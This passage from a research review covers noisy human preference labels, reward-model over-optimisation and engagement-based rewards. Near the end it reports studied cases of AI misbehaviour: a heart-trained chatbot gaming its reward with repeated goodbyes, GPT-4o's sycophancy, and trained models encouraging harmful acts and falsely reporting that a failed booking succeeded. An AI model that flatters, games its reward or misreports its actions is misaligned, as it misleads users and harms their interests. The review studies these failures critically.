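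Zhang and colleagues read samples of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 answer pairs on which annotators diverged and listed the likely causes, allowing more than one for each pair. Differences in length appeared in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Differences in format appeared in 20% and 32%, and requests with more than one reasonable reading in 20% and 22%. Factual or other errors in the answers appeared in only 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes.

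This is plausible, but their method can't establish it. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, and agreed with each other only moderately (κ of about 0.59). Nobody asked the annotators to judge the same pairs again. A tired annotator who clicks the wrong side of the necklace pair produces the same record as one who wants a longer answer. The low agreement on arts topics in 2026 is consistent with their conclusion but does not replicate the study.

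### People who disagree with themselves

Repeat labels would settle much of this, but few datasets include them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If everyone had a firm preference and made only occasional errors, the earlier formula would give an error rate of 20% per label.

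These people agreed with their own earlier judgments no more often than the experts on research reports agreed with each other. If that were typical, much of the apparent disagreement between people would come from individuals changing their own judgments. But ten people are too few to generalize from, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

Some annotators may have no preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term *non-attitude* from survey research for an answer that someone gives only because they were asked. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on three occasions. Non-attitudes vary over time as random error does, but averaging them can't recover a true preference because there isn't one. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases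 in PRISM where the same person's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 of them as non-attitudes. In another 14, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind. These proportions describe only the inconsistent ratings, and the researchers assigned the categories themselves.

They also argue that inconsistency skews results. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, the more inconsistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. These results are a warning against assuming that noise averages out. They don't show that careful people judge requests to be more harmful, though, because someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, and when a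 request deserves a rating near the top of the scale, random mistakes will mostly lower it.

### Annotators who use language models

Annotators can also hand the work to a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid crowdworkers to summarise abstracts and estimated, from keystrokes and an automatic text classifier, that 33–46% had used one. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated around 30%. Asking workers not to use models and making models harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

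Later studies, using different methods, have found that the practice continues. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. In their own survey of researchers, 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers had noticed language model use. The true share of affected projects could be higher, because researchers can't reliably recognise generated text, or lower, because they may suspect workers who just write well.

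All these figures concern written text. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so a worker may have less reason to ask a model, but a worker who does ask one leaves no text to inspect. The HelpSteer3 annotators had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words and were not allowed to use language models, but it is unknown how many complied.

Heavy use of language models by annotators would probably raise agreement figures. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with almost 80% for people. If many annotators consulted similar models, they would make the same mistakes, so kappa would rise as random error became systematic.

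### Checking and paying annotators

Having an expert redo some of an annotator's work is a poor way to catch carelessness when the answers being compared are close in quality. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple model in which an annotator either judges a pair carefully or flips a coin. Suppose 60% of careful people, a group that includes the expert, would choose the longer of two answers. A careful annotator then matches the expert with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, and a coin-flipper with probability 50%. If every pair were this close, telling the two annotators apart would take thousands of checks. If 95% of careful people would choose the same answer, the careful annotator would match the expert about 90% of the time, and a handful of checks would be enough.

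Real datasets contain a mixture. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, on three of the four they examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that could mean having experts check 10% to 50% of a week's work. A company that can pay for that much expert time might as well have the experts do the labelling.

They suggest giving annotators some pairs twice instead. If an annotator is careful on a share η of labels, and careful judgements become guesses the second time with probability δ, the two labels match with probability

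½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

How often an annotator repeats their own choices doesn't depend on other people's tastes. With δ = 0.1, an annotator who is always careful repeats 95% of their choices, and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 86%.

The method depends on δ being small, which it may not be, given the 68% match rate of the ten people above. If they were careful throughout, δ was 0.64. At that value, expert checks would reveal more than repeats do on pairs where over 80% of careful people would choose the same side. Developers could instead repeat only the pairs that the annotator first called clear-cut, although even those had a match rate of only 74%. Repeats also miss systematic error. An annotator who always picks the longer answer passes every time, as does one who always clicks left unless the developer swaps the sides.

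Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare two ways of tying pay to these checks: a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, and pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. They measure how far each falls short of what the developer could achieve if it saw the annotator's effort directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and 1/n for steadily rising pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall by a little over half with the bonus and by three quarters with rising pay.

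These results assume that annotators weigh effort against expected pay, but there is little evidence that bonuses work in practice. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system, and extra pay for the top performers made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Annotators also showed a weak tendency to leave errors unreported, which saved them work. The researchers could score performance directly because the task had right answers, whereas bonuses for preference judgements would have to rely on the much noisier checks described above.

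## What label errors do to training, and where extra labels help

Collecting more labels lets mistakes cancel out if annotators make them independently, if the mistakes don't favour any kind of answer, and if all the labels reflect the same underlying preference. Real feedback often fails at least one of these conditions.

### How random mistakes average out

Suppose all the conditions hold, and each label has the same probability ε of pointing the wrong way. In the Bradley–Terry model, a careful person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is A's reward minus B's. The developer receives a label for A if the person preferred A and no flip occurred, or if the person preferred B and a flip did:

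P(label for A) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

When Δ is zero, this is one half whatever the flip rate ε. When A is better, it stays above one half as long as ε is below one half, so with enough labels the better answer still gets most of them. Flips multiply its lead by 1 − 2ε.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. The sampling error of a percentage falls with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the lead means collecting four times as many. Near a tie, each label therefore carries (1 − 2ε)² of the information it would carry without flips:

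| Flip rate | Labels for an answer that 60% of careful people prefer | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | About 1.6 times as many |
| 25% | 55% | About 4 times |
| 40% | 52% | About 25 times |

When people clearly prefer one answer, a few labels are enough to identify it, but flipped labels make it much harder to measure the strength of the preference, Δ. If 95% of careful people prefer A, a 25% flip rate reduces the share of labels favoring A to 72.5%, and each label then provides only about a seventeenth as much information about the size of Δ as it would without flips.

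A reward model trained without accounting for flipped labels will also underestimate the differences between answers' scores. With a flip rate of 25%, it would fit a true difference of 1 as 0.47 and a true difference of 4 as 1.05. The fitted difference could never exceed 1.10, because even when every labeler prefers the same answer, only 75% of the labels favor it. The answers keep their order, but a serious fault and a moderate one end up with similar scores.

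### Mistakes that more labels don't remove

Annotators' mistakes are correlated when something about the pair misleads many of them, such as an ambiguous request. If the correlation between mistakes on the same pair is 0.1, 100 labels on that pair provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and adding more labels can never raise that above ten. Labelling new pairs still helps, provided the misunderstandings lead annotators to favour different kinds of answer in different pairs.

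New pairs don't help if the mistakes consistently favor one kind of answer. Suppose annotators treat a confident answer as if its reward were higher by a fixed amount b, and so choose it with probability σ(Δ + b). If the confident answer is actually worse by 0.5 (Δ = −0.5) and b is 1, each annotator has a 62% chance of choosing it, and extra labels only make a wrong majority more likely. A reward model that adds 1 to the score of every confident answer fits these labels perfectly, so only a check against something other than these labels can reveal the error.

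The remaining condition is that there is one preference to recover, and it fails when people want different things. Suppose 60% of users want short summaries and 40% want long ones, and each user's reward is 2 higher for the length they prefer. Each user then picks that length 88% of the time, and short summaries receive about 58% of the labels. A reward model fitted to these labels would learn a difference of 0.3, which is a mild preference for short summaries that none of the users has. More labels would only make that estimate more precise.

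Correcting for mistakes can make this worse, because disagreement and error look the same in the labels alone. A method that assumed a 40% flip rate would restore the difference to 2 and treat the labels from people who like long summaries as errors.

Annotators may also fail to recognise their own earlier choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers and justify some of their choices. On four of the 20 trials, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to object 91% of the time, and many defended the answer they had rejected. They couldn't see the two answers together at that point, so they may have forgotten which one they had chosen. The result makes a written justification weaker evidence that a label is right, though it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

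### What happens when researchers flip labels

Shen and colleagues tested how well reward models tolerate random mistakes by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of training pairs. They used four public datasets and models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and concluded that performance holds up until 30–40% of the labels are wrong.

With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their accuracy, but the worst kept only 79%. Measuring retained accuracy makes the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model that fell from 70% to 55% would keep 79% of its accuracy but lose three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

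The models also became less confident, with predicted probabilities moving towards one half, as the formula implies. On UltraFeedback, a dataset that language models labelled, calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 at a 30% flip rate. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often it is right. A lower value doesn't necessarily mean a better model, because a model that gave every pair a probability of 50% could have no calibration error and would be useless.

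Wu replicated the pattern in 2026 on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons, with models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 10% of the labels changed which answer the smaller model scored higher in 11% of test pairs, but most of these changes cancelled out, so accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula predicts this halving at 25% for near-ties and at lower rates for clear preferences, so the larger model held up better than expected. A developer who monitors only accuracy could miss most of this damage.

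Randomly flipped labels can also make a reward model more biased toward long answers. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of labels were flipped. The model apparently relied more on length as the labels became less informative.

Errors in graded labels seem to have a similar effect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 84% to 76%. A random label favors the better response about half the time, so replacing half the labels is roughly comparable to flipping 25% of them.

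The effect of label errors depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences, the smaller model reordered 40% of test pairs. Flipping the 30% with the largest differences led it to reorder 23%. People probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but this test exaggerates the danger because Wu flipped every selected label, whereas annotators who were guessing would get about half of them right.

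Nobody knows the true flip rate of a public dataset. According to Wu, researchers and annotators agreed on 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons. If both groups made independent mistakes equally often, each would be wrong about 25% of the time, though some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the dataset's labels are noisy. That looks too high if the noise is random mistakes, because even a researcher who was always right would then agree with the annotators only 61% of the time, less than the 63% Wu reports.

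### Correcting the training loss

A developer who knows the flip rate can change the training penalty to allow for it. Call the ordinary penalties for the two possible labels ℓ(A) and ℓ(B). The corrected penalty when the label is A is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(A) − εℓ(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

and the penalty for B swaps the two terms. Take the earlier reward model that gives A a 73% chance of winning, so that ℓ(A) is 0.31 and ℓ(B) is 1.31. With a flip rate of 25%, the corrected penalties are −0.19 and 1.81. If A is the true choice, three quarters of the labels will be for A, and the average penalty is 0.75 × (−0.19) + 0.25 × 1.81 = 0.31, exactly what a clean label would give.

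The correction removes the distortion but does not restore lost information, so the developer still needs the extra labels. The corrected penalty also has no lower limit, so a model can keep reducing it by widening the difference between the two answers. If the pair has only one label, no opposing label limits this.

The flip rate is also unlikely to be the same for every pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability for each one. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts this probability from the lengths of the answers, how probable the language model finds them, and how far apart their rewards are. It then trains the language model on

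−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled choice and ε is now the estimate for that pair. Training alternates between improving the estimates and improving the language model. If the estimated flip probability is zero, the method is the same as ordinary DPO. At one half it ignores the pair, and above one half it trains towards the opposite choice.

Xu, Ye and colleagues compared FA-DPO with DPO and with rDPO, which applies the constant-rate correction above to DPO. These are the accuracies of a 1-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, tested on labels without added flips:

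| Share of training labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 70% | 73% |
| 20% | 59% | 62% | 70% |
| 40% | 52% | 48% | 71% |

FA-DPO barely declines, but the test favored it because the researchers chose which labels to flip with a formula based on the same kinds of features that the method uses. They gave the estimator only the length features, so it lacked part of the formula but still modeled the right kind of pattern. Human mistakes may be less predictable. Without added flips, FA-DPO raised accuracy by five points, but its written answers did no better than DPO's when a language model judged them (both had a 67% win rate).

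A more basic obstacle to estimating flip probabilities from the labels alone is that a pair on which people split 60 to 40 may be a clear choice with many mistakes or a close one with few. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore use a small set of trusted labels. They work with single answers rated good or bad, and for each answer they estimate the probability that it is rated bad if it is good, and good if it is bad. They use these estimates to correct the ratings, and adjust the estimates until the corrected ratings resemble the trusted ratings of similar answers. They then train a reward model with a version of the corrected penalty above that allows two flip rates.

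The experiments used 5% of the original training labels as the trusted set. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers, a reward model trained without any correction explained 65% of the variation in the clean test labels. Correcting with a single shared flip rate raised this to 69%, and using separate rates for each answer raised it to 80%. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the uncorrected model did worse than always predicting the average, while the full method explained 34% of the variation.

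Pan and colleagues simulated these flips too. They used a model trained on the clean data to make some labels more likely to flip than others, so the experiments don't show how well the method would find real mistakes. Their example shows the risk of calling every disagreement an error. One answer offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. They describe both as appropriate, but treat the practical answer as the true preference and a choice of the sympathetic one as noise. Correcting that choice would make the model worse for a user who wanted sympathy.

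### What a correct comparison leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate comparison doesn't record how much better one answer is. The Bradley–Terry model estimates this from how often people choose each answer, but that measures agreement rather than importance. Nearly everyone would choose a summary without a typo over the same summary with one, or a correct budget figure over a wrong one, so both pairs would look equally clear-cut however many people labelled them.

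Asking annotators to rate the strength of each preference helps, but people use rating scales differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing annotators two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. For example, an annotator might prefer one response because it gives the correct budget figure and another because it avoids a typo, and judge the first preference stronger. Training then pushes the reward difference in the stronger pair above the difference in the weaker one. It treats the weaker difference as a fixed target, because otherwise the model could reduce its penalty by reversing the weaker preference.

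They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model, using UltraFeedback's scores to decide which preferences were stronger. In the version that drew pairs of preferences at random, the model's answers beat those of ordinary DPO on 62.4% of prompts, compared with 61.3% for a method that used the actual score differences and 54.9% for one that required the same minimum difference for every pair. The gain over using the actual scores is small, but the result suggests that simple comparisons of strength can replace numerical ratings.

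Another version gave weak preferences more influence. It predicted which answer was better in 80% of test pairs, compared with 71% for ordinary DPO, but its answers won only 57.8% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues found that it had become better at judging close pairs but worse at judging clear ones. Accuracy counts every pair equally, so accuracy can rise even as a model gets worse at the distinctions that matter most.

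No person supplied the strength labels. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences directly, and the win rate was again about 62%, although accuracy hardly changed. In both experiments the judge was a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, which agreed with GPT-4.1-mini only 69% of the time. These experiments did not test whether people can reliably compare the strength of two preferences, and people would have to read four answers for each question.

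A comparison also doesn't record why the annotator chose one output over the other. If an annotator prefers a summary that is both shorter and more accurate, the label doesn't show which quality led to the choice. More comparisons help only if some of them separate length from accuracy, for example by pairing a short, inaccurate summary with a long, accurate one.

### Choosing what people label

Developers can get more from a limited budget by asking people about the pairs where their judgement is most likely to change the label. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has a language model label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. The method automatically keeps labels that the reward model's scores strongly support and reverses those they strongly contradict. People label the pairs where the scores contradict the label less strongly, because these are likely to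 be difficult or mislabelled.

The process then repeats with a new reward model. Each human label counts four times in training, so that the far more numerous machine labels don't outweigh the human ones, and the method leaves out many of the machine labels judged least reliable. Without these two steps, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on HH-RLHF by less than one point, compared with almost 13 points for the full method.

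On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the data raised the reward model's accuracy from 75% to 90%. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, labels for 7% raised it from 79% to 88%. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised accuracy far less. Language models trained on the datasets with targeted labels had slightly higher win rates against a model without preference training than models trained on full sets of human labels did (58.1% versus 55.7% on HH-RLHF, and 62.3% versus 60.2% on TL;DR).

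The 6–7% figure is too optimistic, however, because Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues collected no new human labels. They reused the labels in the public datasets, after training a reward model on all of them and reversing those that did not match its predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. The experiments then treated the reversed labels as correct, including when they stood in for answers from people.

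They tested whether the reversals were justified by training language models on both versions. On HH-RLHF, the win rate was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% with the reversed ones. On TL;DR, it rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%. The reversals seem to have corrected more mistakes than they introduced, at least as measured by the language model used to judge the answers. But the reversals may also have removed accurate labels from people with unusual tastes.

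The reversals matter for the cost estimate because the cleaned labels depended on human labels for the whole dataset, not just 6% of it. They also made the target easier, since a reward model had already removed the labels it couldn't predict. A developer who had people label only the hardest 6% of pairs would get some wrong labels, and the researchers acknowledge that mistakes are concentrated in those pairs. Targeted labelling probably saves considerable effort, but this experiment can't show how much.

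Any method that selects uncertain pairs faces a related problem. More labels help if the reward model is uncertain because it has seen few similar examples, but not if it is uncertain because people disagree. Labelling a few of the selected pairs several times would help distinguish the two cases.

Selecting pairs whose answers are very different is a simpler approach, but it may not help larger models. Shen and colleagues found that such pairs often improved a 350-million-parameter reward model more than random pairs did, but made little difference for models of a billion parameters or more. They also found that larger datasets didn't reliably improve results on RewardBench. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF, so a small set of relevant pairs can be more useful than a larger set of less relevant ones.

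### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

Errors in a reward model become more serious once a developer uses it to choose answers or train on them. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and selecting the highest score favours both. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. If the developer generates 64 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, on average half of its apparent advantage over the average answer is error.

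In this simple case, the chosen answer still improves as the number of candidates grows, but only by half as much as its score. Quality can fall if the error grows with some feature of the answers, such as length. A reward model that scores long answers too highly may do little harm among answers of ordinary length. But once training pushes the language model towards much longer answers, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. This is called *over-optimisation*. Wu cites earlier experiments in which the reward model's score eventually diverged from true quality.

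Reinforcement learning can magnify a small reward error considerably. In the relation that DPO relies on, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best language model under that penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward / β) and by a factor shared by all responses to the prompt. If β is 0.5 and the reward model overrates a response by 2, that response becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely relative to the others as it would be with the correct score. Raising β to 2 reduces this to about 2.7 times. A higher β also holds back responses that deserve their high scores, because the penalty doesn't distinguish errors from real improvements.

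Wu tested the milder method of picking the best of several answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu used reward models trained with different shares of flipped labels to select the best ones. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selections. The more labels Wu had flipped, the smaller the improvement, and with half of them flipped the selected answers were no better than random ones. Yet the flawed reward models' own scores kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady progress. The reward model used for scoring was trained on labels from the same annotators, so the test measures the harm done by the added flips but would miss any bias those annotators shared.

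Extra labels are particularly useful if people judge the answers that the reward model currently scores highest. Its errors on those answers have the most influence, and the answers may differ greatly from those in the original dataset. Annotators can correct the reward model if it has overrated them by chance or because it lacked similar examples, but not if they make the same mistake.

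## Clicks and reactions as a training reward

A user can click because an answer was useful, because it was pleasant, because they agreed with it or because the conversation was over. Training on clicks makes a model produce more of whatever makes people click, so the reason for the clicks matters.

An early example is *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018), which used eBay product titles translated automatically from English into Spanish. Shoppers rated about 69,000 translated titles from one to five stars, giving 148,000 ratings in total. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same titles, their ratings had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). The experts barely agreed with each other either (κ = 0.12), so translated titles may be hard to rate. A shopper who gave one star may also have disliked the product,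 its picture or the purchase.

Training directly on the star ratings did not improve the translation model. It scored 28.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and scored the same when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random. Imitating only five-star translations raised the score to 34.4, but imitating a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.2. The model improved because it had seen more product titles, and the shoppers' ratings made little difference.

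The researchers had better results with behaviour during a search. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it and searched its English listings, and the shopper clicked on one of the translated titles. Training then rewarded words in the title that matched the query. For example, a shopper who had searched for "candado" (a lock) should see "candado" in the title and not "cerradura", another word for lock. On a measure of how well titles matched queries, the original model scored 46%, a model that only imitated logged translations scored 63%, and the model with the matching reward scored 68%. BLEU hardly differed between the last two. The improvement seems to have come mainly from the query, which gave the shoppers' own words for what they wanted, and the click on its own seems to have added little.

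### Meta's experiment with hearts

A heart on a chatbot's message comes with no such query to explain it. Han and colleagues chose hearts because of their link to retention. They compared new users' first-day hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down with whether those users were active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts sent. A heart ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds.

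This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both leave more hearts and come back more often. The correlation is also weak at realistic heart rates. If the ratio means hearts per message and hearts did cause people to return, raising the rate from 0.1% to 0.128% would improve the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict hearts. At the natural rate of 0.1%, a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart, so they raised the share of responses with hearts to 10% of their million training examples. This makes every predicted probability too high, but it shouldn't by itself change how the model ranks responses.

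The resulting model predicted hearts well. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often live users gave hearts. But it was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely helped with the refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to offset this.

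Some of that 85% probably reflects the conversation rather than the response. Hearts cluster in companionship chats, so the reward model can get many cases right by recognising the type of chat. Han and colleagues split up the pairs in a public dataset to test whether ratings of unrelated responses can replace direct comparisons, and lost only about 3% in accuracy. But each label in that dataset came from comparing two answers to the same prompt, so no type of prompt attracted more positive labels than another, as companionship chats do with hearts.

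Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used a helpfulness reward based on annotators' comparisons, weighted 0.7, and a safety reward, weighted 0.3. The heart reward was weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training reinforced the one that scored highest on the reward for that set of prompts. They then randomly assigned users to the versions.

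| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is clearly above zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The smaller increase is less certain, with an interval of 1% to 19%. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can leave many hearts.

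Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the lightly heart-trained model and 16% for the heavily heart-trained one. These figures come from the helpfulness reward model, not from users in the live test, and they are hard to interpret as percentages because the model's score has no natural zero. The Bradley–Terry formula suggests a real loss, but a less dramatic one than 16% implies. If the drop was the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the lightly trained model's about 52% of the time, and to the heavily trained model's about 56% of the time.

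The heart rate can also rise without any answer getting better, because people change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can improve on its target by leading users to send prompts it already handles well. Suppose companionship chats receive hearts on 0.2% of messages and everything else on 0.05%. If companionship grows from 50% to 60% of traffic, the overall heart rate rises by 12%, although neither kind of chat has improved. Such a shift can't fully explain Meta's result, since heart rates also rose within particular kinds of use. Adaptation can also reveal a real improvement, because a new ability may not show up in a test until users learn to ask for it.

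### Why the model said goodbye

The model trained with the higher weight on heart reactions sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, mostly when the user's message was unclear. In another example from Han and colleagues, the model replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The cause was in the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart as the average message. Typically, the user gets what they wanted, the model says a friendly goodbye, and the user gives the goodbye a heart, though they were already satisfied before it. A reward model trained on such data scores farewells highly, so the language model can get high scores by saying goodbye without first helping anyone.

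Farewells explain very little of the 28% increase in hearts, though. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to receive a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. The most likely cause of the rest is tone. The models trained on hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while the length of their answers hardly changed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

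A warmer tone is harder to judge than repeated goodbyes, which are clearly a fault and which a developer can count. Warmth may be exactly what someone wants after a bad day, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a budget figure is right, and the heart reward can hardly distinguish a correct figure from a wrong one. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. In this experiment, they instead tried several weights for the heart reward and found no repetitive farewells at a lower weight.

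### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning that it aimed to please the user. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

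The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and says only that each change may have played a part. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

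A simple example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. With 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. The order reverses when the weight on thumbs passes one third, and several small changes could together pass that point even if none would alone. OpenAI published neither the weights it gave these signals nor a version of GPT-4o trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown whether this happened, and the episode doesn't prove that thumbs made the model sycophantic.

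The OpenAI case is better evidence about testing. The new model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried it. The company judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people click thumbs up for flattery, a model trained on those ratings will do well in a test that counts them, so the test can't expose the problem. OpenAI's launch checks also didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy.

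The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off or worried about its tone, though none of the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. However, developers have to wait to measure long-term satisfaction, and by then many things other than one answer will have affected it.

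### Approval of harmful answers

Users' ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, suggest that what users approve of can differ from what is good for them in more serious ways. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automatic classifiers to find conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user hands over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. The model confirmed elaborate stories of persecution in some of these conversations, and in others it wrote entire romantic conversations for users to send word for word.

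Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in the data on thumbs up and thumbs down, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline across the kinds of disempowerment examined.

Timing could explain some of this. A few users sent a message the model had drafted and later said they regretted it. A thumbs up on the draft would reflect how it looked before anyone had replied. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to a model, in which case the thumbs up would accurately reflect what they want. The comparison is observational, so the topics of these conversations or the kinds of people who have them could account for part of the difference. It also doesn't show how training on those ratings would affect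 a model.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran that training with simulated users. They started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. In each round, a language model playing the users rated its answers, the researchers marked especially good and bad conversations as thumbs up and thumbs down, and they trained on these with KTO. The newly trained model then produced the conversations for the next round. They did this in four settings:

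- In *therapy-talk*, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them, and sometimes advised them how to go about it.
- In *action-advice*, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, and gave better ratings after a good experience. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
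- In *political-questions*, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion the question implied, however extreme.
- In *booking-assistance*, a booking failed in a way the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that it had succeeded, to act as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared in models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

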